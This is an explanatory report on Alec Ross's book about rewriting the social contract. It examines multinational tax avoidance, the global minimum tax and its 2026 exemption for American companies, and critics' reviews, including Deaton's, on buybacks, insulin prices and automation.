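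Google's figures count against Ross's statement that it moved "the vast majority of its global earnings" to Bermuda, because a company that owed so much American tax must have recorded a large share of its profit in the United States. His description fits Google's foreign profits much better.

### How much governments lose

The EU Tax Observatory (2023), a research centre directed by the economist Gabriel Zucman, estimated that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they recorded outside their home countries. The lost revenue was roughly $250 billion a year, nearly 10% of all corporate tax collected. American companies did about 40% of the shifting.

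Zucman, Thomas Tørsløv and Ludvig Wier developed the method behind these numbers, which compares profits with wages. In 2015, foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, many times the ratio at local firms. The economists treated the excess in such countries as shifted profit. Some of it may really have been earned there, since a drug factory full of expensive equipment earns more per worker than a hotel does.

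Other estimates differ widely. Common Dreams (2019) cites the IMF for a loss of at least $500 billion a year. IMF researchers had reached figures of that size by measuring how each country's corporate tax base responds to other countries' tax rates and projecting the long-run effect. In 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, put the loss at $100 billion to $240 billion. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson later showed that a widely used American dataset counts some foreign profits twice, once in the subsidiary that earns them and again in the holding company that owns it. Their correction cut one estimate of the American loss from at least 30% of corporate tax revenue to less than 10%. Zucman's team relies on other data for its main results, so this criticism affects its estimate less. A global loss of about $200 billion a year is well supported, and $500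 billion is at the high end.

Ross's 99% claim does not follow even from a high estimate. Kimberly Clausing, whose work Blouin and Robinson criticised, estimated that the United States lost about $100 billion in revenue in 2017. Divided among some 150 million individual tax returns, that is about $650 each. But Congress would have to use the money for tax cuts rather than services or less borrowing, and around 40% of American households owe no federal income tax to cut. Shareholders would pay most of the extra corporate tax, and in official American models workers are assumed to bear up to a quarter of it through lower wages. Most readers could gain overall if a government chose to arrange it that way.

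### The 15% floor

If closing one loophole only opens another, the obvious remedy is a rule based on the tax companies actually pay, whatever technique they use to reduce it. Ross has been clearer that technology giants should pay their fair share than about how to make them do it. Apart from a tax on buybacks, the proposal most closely tied to him is the global minimum tax. In The Wiggin Sessions' *Alec Ross—Rewriting Our Social Contract for the Digital Economy*, he discussed how tax legislation could begin to rewrite the social contract, and the programme's notes link to the minimum tax framework.

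Governments agreed on that framework in October 2021, a month after the book came out. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, and a co-author trace the reform to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments imposed austerity while leaks and parliamentary hearings revealed how little tax rich people and large companies paid on income from abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What in the World Is a Global Minimum Tax?* reports support from 137 countries and an expected gain of more than $150 billion a year.

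Setting the minimum rate at 15% gave up a good deal of revenue. According to Social Europe, the EU Tax Observatory had calculated that a 15% minimum would bring EU countries €50 billion a year, compared with about €100 billion at the 21% President Biden first proposed and €170 billion at 25%.

The tax applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million (Deloitte, 2026), and countries began applying it in January 2024. A group calculates its tax rate separately for each country. If the rate is below 15%, that country may collect the difference first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates may. An exemption based on a small percentage of payroll and physical assets protects some of the profit from real activity, but gives almost nothing to an affiliate that holds only patents.

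This order gives havens a reason to raise their own taxes. Foreign Affairs' *Ending the Race to the Bottom* gave the example of a country that charges 3%, where the American government would collect the other 12%. The low rate would save the company nothing, so the haven might as well collect the money itself. Bermuda, where Google's royalties used to end up, introduced a 15% corporate tax for large multinationals in 2025. Ireland raised its rate for them to 15% in 2024.

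### The American exemption

Congress never adopted the agreement. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. House Republicans then passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied top-up taxes to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the two rules that let foreign countries collect the top-up tax when a tax haven does not, and Congress dropped the proposed tax increase.

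On 5 January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted that exemption. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the exemption is based on the G7's view that existing American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. It covers financial years starting in 2026 or later, but according to EY (2026), American groups still owe the top-up taxes that host countries charge on profits recorded there.

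A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) called the agreement a surrender, because American law pools a company's foreign profits while the global rules apply to each country separately. Suppose the group in the table is American and has another $100 million of profit in a second country that taxes at 25%. Its foreign profit is then $200 million, and its foreign tax is $27.5 million. The United States charges 12.6% on the pool, or $25.2 million, and credits 90% of the foreign tax, or $24.75 million. Leaving aside smaller adjustments, the group owes the US government $450,000. Under the global rules, its top-up would have been $13.5 million.

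The exemption for American groups costs little as long as havens keep their own 15% taxes, since a subsidiary in Bermuda pays 15% there whoever owns it. But the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands still have no corporate tax, and havens that mostly serve American companies now have less reason to keep theirs. If a haven drops its tax, foreign governments can no longer collect the difference from those companies. American groups make up nearly a quarter of those covered by the minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power*, and the EU Tax Observatory estimates that they account for a much larger share of profit shifting.

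Evidence of how much the minimum tax raises is only starting to appear, so most published figures are forecasts. Grant Thornton noted that American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025, and the first returns were due as early as June 2026. In 2024, before the American exemption, the OECD predicted that the tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The EU Tax Observatory had already halved its own forecast because of other exemptions.

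The table roughly shows how incentives have changed for a group that the rules fully cover. Moving a dollar of profit from a country with a 25% tax rate to one with no tax used to save 25 cents and now saves 10, so profit shifting is less attractive but still worthwhile.

### A cartel of governments?

Some economists think governments should not have agreed on a minimum tax at all. *The Tax Cartel*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that minimum rates limit tax competition and move authority from national governments to less accountable international bodies. On this view, governments that fix a minimum tax behave like companies that fix a minimum price, and taxpayers lose the protection of being able to move somewhere with lower taxes.

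The comparison works best for real investment. A small country far from large markets may need a low tax rate to attract a factory, and a minimum rate takes away part of that advantage. The comparison works badly for the royalty in the table, because the company moves only its profit, on paper, and the haven collects revenue by helping it pay less tax to another country. The exemption for payroll and equipment roughly follows this distinction, though it is small.

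The complaint about accountability is stronger. Each legislature votes on its own minimum tax, but the last of the three collection rules could let one country tax profits that a foreign company earned in its home country, under laws that voters there had chosen. American Republicans objected most strongly to that rule.

### Taxing companies where their customers are

A minimum tax does little for the countries where a company makes its sales. The Tax Justice Network's *Taxing multinationals, unitary-style* (2024) describes a more radical alternative, which treats the whole group as one company and divides its worldwide profit among countries by a formula. Alison Schultz, a researcher there, gives the example of a carmaker with designers in the Netherlands, assembly workers in India and a tenth of its customers in Brazil. If half the profit is allocated by employees and half by sales, Brazil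 may tax 5% of the total, at whatever rate it likes. A royalty between two affiliates would not change that share, because it cancels out when the group adds up its profit. Agreeing on the formula is difficult because countries with factories want to count workers, while countries with consumers want to count sales.

The 2021 agreement contained a limited version of this idea. For companies with revenue above €20 billion, it would have let market countries tax a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin. A company with €100 billion in sales and €30 billion in profit would have had €5 billion of that profit reallocated. Negotiators published a treaty in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, where it needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Bocconi University concluded that no technical solution had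 yet satisfied all the national interests involved.

Several countries have instead taxed the revenue of digital companies directly. Google said in 2021 that it supported giving more taxing rights to the countries where companies have their customers, but called these taxes "essentially tariffs". Trump has also treated them as tariffs. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

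According to RegFollower, critics of the January 2026 agreement say it has shifted momentum for reform to the United Nations, where developing countries have more votes than at the OECD. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the terms for negotiating a tax convention, with an early protocol on income from cross-border services in a digital economy. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the other countries are due to deliver a text in 2027.

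## How did reviewers receive the book, and are their objections sound?

Angus Deaton, the book's harshest reviewer, admired its chapter on tax avoidance. Deaton won the 2015 Nobel prize in economics and, with Anne Case, wrote *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), about rising deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide among Americans without a college degree. In The New York Times Book Review, he called the tax chapter the best "by far" and likened it to watching "a master jewel thief at work". But he thought much of Ross's analysis had an innocence that was sometimes charming but "more often incoherent or infuriating". Book Marks, a website that collects and grades reviews, rated his review "Mixed". Its overall grade for the book was "Good", based on four reviews, according to the online bookshop Tertulia.

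### The favourable notices

Two of the kinder reviews came from Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly, trade journals that librarians and booksellers read when deciding what to order. Both appeared in late June 2021, eleven weeks before publication. Kirkus called the book a "provocative, well-made case" and its argument "evenhanded but decidedly liberal". Publishers Weekly called it a "trenchant survey" and a must-read for anyone trying to understand the present. Neither challenged any of the book's arguments or numbers. Kirkus quoted the $50 trillion passage as a "stark observation", although the passage's two figures cover different periods.

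Another review, excerpted on Book Marks, praised the examples of tax avoidance and of the failed hurricane relief in Puerto Rico. It also credited Ross with "an actionable roadmap of solutions", which Deaton thought the book lacked.

The description "evenhanded" is generous. In his first chapter, published as Macmillan's *Shareholder and Stakeholder Capitalism*, Ross explains why Friedman's ideas appealed to people in the stagnant 1970s. But he also writes that "all the growth in the last few decades" went to senior executives and shareholders, even though typical workers' pay also grew, if slowly.

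The book also made Bloomberg Businessweek's list of the best books of 2021, but this is less of a critical judgement than it sounds. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The 49 Most Fascinating, Mind-Blowing, Challenging, Hilarious, and Urgent Titles* explains that the company has its more than 2,500 journalists ask the newsmakers they cover for their favourites. The publisher attributes to the magazine the comment that Ross "astutely captures the changing landscape of society", but those words probably came from whoever nominated the book.

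### What the publishers printed

The publisher's praise page, reproduced by Barnes & Noble, mixes these reviews with endorsements from prominent people, some of whom knew Ross from government. Hillary Clinton was his boss, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who calls his solutions "bold but realistic", ran policy planning at the State Department while he worked there. NetGalley, a service that gives reviewers early copies, lists Slaughter's endorsement as advance praise. Penguin Australia also includes praise for Ross's previous book, clearly labelled as such. Some of it comes from Eric Schmidt, who was chief executive of Google for much of the time it used the tax arrangement that Ross attacks.

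The publishers quoted Deaton less carefully. He wrote that the best chapter "is an immensely (and unusually) readable account" of how tax havens serve multinationals. The American publisher quoted only the middle of that sentence, so the "account" appears to be the whole book. It put the fragment after Deaton's remark that Ross's view is "from above", which was a criticism. The September 2022 paperback carried the same quotation.

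Penguin, the British publisher, attached Deaton's fragment about the tax chapter to a neutral summary of the book's argument. A longer version of the quotation, on the site of the Polish bookseller Kraina Książek, includes his mention of a jewel thief, which was also only about the tax chapter. Penguin misrepresented Kirkus in a similar way. Kirkus had reported Ross's view that government ceded authority to corporations, but Penguin cut the words "notes the author", which made the claim appear to be the reviewer's own.

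### A view from above?

Deaton's full complaint was that Ross sees things as a policy wonk does, not as "the people nor even the politicians" do. David Petraeus, the former CIA director, inadvertently supported this complaint when he praised the book's "wonderful bird's-eye view from the heights of government and international business".

Ross's life does not fit the description very well. He grew up in Charleston, West Virginia, and began his career teaching in a poor part of Baltimore, where he learned that "talent is everywhere but opportunity is not", according to Work and Life Podcast's *Ep 221. Alec Ross*. In 2018 he ran for the Democratic nomination for governor of Maryland and won about 2% of the vote.

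The first chapter opens with ordinary people, too. Gabriella Corley, a girl in Elkins, West Virginia, has Type 1 diabetes and an allergy to her first brand of insulin. Her mother, an administrative assistant, and her father, a janitor, earn about $60,000 a year and spend between $14,000 and $18,000 of it on health care. Alec Smith, a restaurant manager in Minneapolis, was about to become too old for his parents' insurance. His own plan would have cost more than $400 a month and paid nothing until he had spent $8,000. He went without insurance, rationed his insulin to last until payday, and died.

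Deaton's objection is wrong about whom Ross writes about, but stronger on how he explains their troubles. After the insulin stories, the chapter turns to the ideas of Friedman and of Robert Bork, the judge who argued that monopolies were acceptable unless they raised prices for consumers. Ross says the trigger for the growth of corporate power was "a single idea, a single sentence even", meaning Friedman's line about the social responsibility of business. He then describes hostile takeovers, in which raiders bought struggling companies, loaded them with debt and cut jobs, and argues that other managers copied the raiders to avoid being next. This is a better explanation than Friedman's line, because it shows why managers who had never read Friedman would behave as he recommended.

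Ross also stretches some of the evidence about patients. He writes that a Yale study found a quarter of diabetics in the United States using less insulin than prescribed because of its cost, but the researchers surveyed only 199 patients at one clinic in New Haven. A later national survey put the figure at about one in six insulin users, which is still alarming.

### Innocence about the past

The same chapter partly supports Deaton's charge of innocence. Ross contrasts today's insulin makers with the scientists who sold their patent to the University of Toronto for three Canadian dollars. He also contrasts them with George W. Merck, the drug company president who said in 1950 that medicine was for people, not for profits. Merck's next words were "The profits follow", and he added that the better his company had remembered this principle, the larger its profits had been. He was recommending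 good conduct as a route to profit, which Friedman could have endorsed.

The old social contract did not keep insulin makers honest either. In 1941 a federal grand jury indicted three American producers, including Eli Lilly, for fixing the price of insulin. Lawsuits that Ross cites accuse Lilly and two other companies of acting as a cartel today. The difference between the two periods may owe more to how firmly governments enforced competition law than to what executives believed. Ross makes that argument himself when he discusses Bork, but the nostalgia for kinder companies obscures it.

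### Buybacks, the climate and safety nets

Deaton is "all for banning buybacks", or taxing them, but cannot see how this would fight climate change or reduce the need for safety nets. Ross partly answers this objection in his chapter, where he argues that under shareholder capitalism any significant investment in employees or the environment became a liability. If companies sent less cash to shareholders, they would have more to spend on wages and cleaner production.

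On wages, William Lazonick argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Scourge of Corporate Financialization* that without buybacks, low-paid workers at companies such as Walmart, McDonald's and Disney could have had substantial raises, which would have pushed up low pay elsewhere. In the year to January 2023 Walmart spent $9.9 billion on buybacks, enough to pay each of its about 1.6 million American employees roughly $6,200 before tax. Many would then have needed less public help. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found Walmart and McDonald's among the largest employers of people on food stamps and Medicaid in the states it studied.

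But if buybacks were banned, Walmart could raise its dividend instead. Buybacks also vary a great deal from year to year, whereas employers find it hard to take back a raise. Two years later, Walmart spent $4.5 billion on buybacks, less than half as much.

Deaton is right about the climate, and a ban on buybacks could even do harm, because an oil company that cannot buy back stock may spend the cash on drilling. ExxonMobil and Chevron together spent about $26 billion on buybacks in 2022. In his State of the Union address the following February, President Biden criticized oil companies for buying back stock instead of investing in more domestic production.

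A tax on buybacks has a clearer connection to the climate than a ban does, because it raises money. The 1% tax that Congress passed in 2022 was part of the Inflation Reduction Act, which also provided roughly $370 billion for clean energy and climate programmes. Official forecasters expected the tax to raise about $74 billion over ten years, a fifth of that amount. But the connection depends on Congress, which in 2025 cut back many of the clean energy subsidies and kept the tax.

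### Who would bring the change about?

Deaton also thought Ross should have explained which policies would work, what "practical coalitions" might support them, and how to stop what he called the plundering of the dispossessed. The favourable reviewers have a point about policies. The global minimum tax, which Ross has discussed, came with a rate, a forum for negotiations and governments that already backed it. Most of his other proposals, as the reviewers describe them, are closer to aims. A legislator could not tell from "fair compensation" what to vote for. Equitable Growth's *To restore democracy, end shareholder primacy at U.S. corporations* is more useful here because it treats shareholder power as a legal framework that lawmakers can change, and proposes curbs on buybacks and executive pay as part of a plan to give workers a say in corporate decisions.

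Ross has less to offer on coalitions. He writes that American and European workers reined in companies in the early twentieth century "through labor unions and the ballot box". Yet he thinks no effective labour movement exists today, and Kirkus reports his view that union politics in West Virginia have become "nativist" as the state has grown poorer. His historical example therefore depends on a movement he believes has since lost its strength. He discussed the problem on Andrew Yang's podcast, but a substitute for unions would still need a way to win votes in Congress.

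He could have pointed to possible allies. Lazonick notes that unions of flight attendants, miners and freight-rail workers have called for an end to buybacks. On the right, Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, proposed in 2019 to tax buybacks like dividends. The buyback tax that Congress passed owed more to bargaining than to the unions or the right. Kyrsten Sinema, whose vote the Democrats needed, refused to accept a higher tax on the earnings of private equity managers, so the party added the buyback tax to replace the revenue.

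The best example of a coalition is in Ross's own first chapter. Before Alec Smith died, his mother, Nicole Smith-Holt, had done nothing political except vote. She recruited other bereaved parents, and at a protest outside Eli Lilly's headquarters in 2019 she stood in the road reading out the names of the dead until police arrested her. In April 2020 Minnesota passed a law, named after her son, that limited the co-payment for an emergency supply of insulin to $35. Ross reports that she knew one state's law would not fix the system.

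Later events show how much Deaton's question matters. In 2022 Congress capped the price of insulin at $35 a month for people on Medicare, the public insurance for the elderly. A cap for private insurance won 57 votes in the Senate, including seven Republicans, but needed 60. In March 2023 Eli Lilly announced that it would cut the list price of its most common insulins by 70%, and its two rivals soon announced large cuts of their own. One reason was public anger, as campaigners had made high prices embarrassing. Another was a provision of the 2021 pandemic relief act, due to take effect in 2024, under which companies that had raised prices steeply could owe Medicaid, the insurance programme for the poor, more in rebates than they charged for the drug. A chapter on how to combine campaigns with rules like this one would have answered Deaton well.

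### The missing technology chapter

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, complained that the book has no full chapter on how technology will change the social contract. Ross made his name writing about technology, so readers of his first book could reasonably have expected one.

Ross's best defence is that the contract is a political choice. The German Marshall Fund, announcing an event with him, said that whether people will rewrite it is "a very human question that we cannot outsource to algorithms". The same machines can leave workers better or worse off depending on the law, so a book about power can reasonably concentrate on laws. But Ross has also given technology as the reason for a new contract. According to the summary of his Aspen Ideas talk, a rewrite may be due because the economy is moving from industry to information and knowledge. If that transition broke the old terms,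 readers need to know how.

Plenty of research on automation was available by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That June, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that automation accounted for 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure over the previous four decades, mainly by reducing the relative pay of people who did routine tasks. Other economists dispute how much automation explains, but if the estimate is roughly right, changing what companies owe their shareholders would address only part of the problem.

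The subject would also have suited Ross's chapter on tax. In a 2020 paper with Andrea Manera, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, and software and equipment at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. A company could therefore save tax by replacing a worker with a machine even when the machine was no more productive. Business Standard's complaint is sound even without hindsight about AI.

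### The right and Italy

Free-market critics seem not to have responded to the book. The closest thing to a response from the American right is a Fox News Radio interview in which Dana Perino, President George W. Bush's former press secretary, asked Ross about shareholder and stakeholder capitalism.

A free-market reviewer could have challenged Ross's account of insulin prices. Ross reports that a vial's price rose from $14 in 2001 to $275 in 2019, and blames companies that used their market power to increase profit margins. But manufacturers pay part of the list price back as rebates to the middlemen who decide which drugs an insurer will cover. A Senate investigation published in January 2021 found that Sanofi, one of the three big producers, had offered one middleman rebates of 2% to 4% in 2013, and that its rebates reached 56% by 2018. Regulation also slowed competition. Until July 2021,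 the Food and Drug Administration had not approved any insulin that pharmacists could substitute for a brand-name version without a new prescription. Patients such as Alec Smith still paid close to the list price, but the makers' greed explains less of the increase than Ross suggests.

Apple Books lists the Italian edition as *I furiosi anni venti*. Journalists in Italy, where Ross teaches, seem to have interviewed him more often than they reviewed the book.
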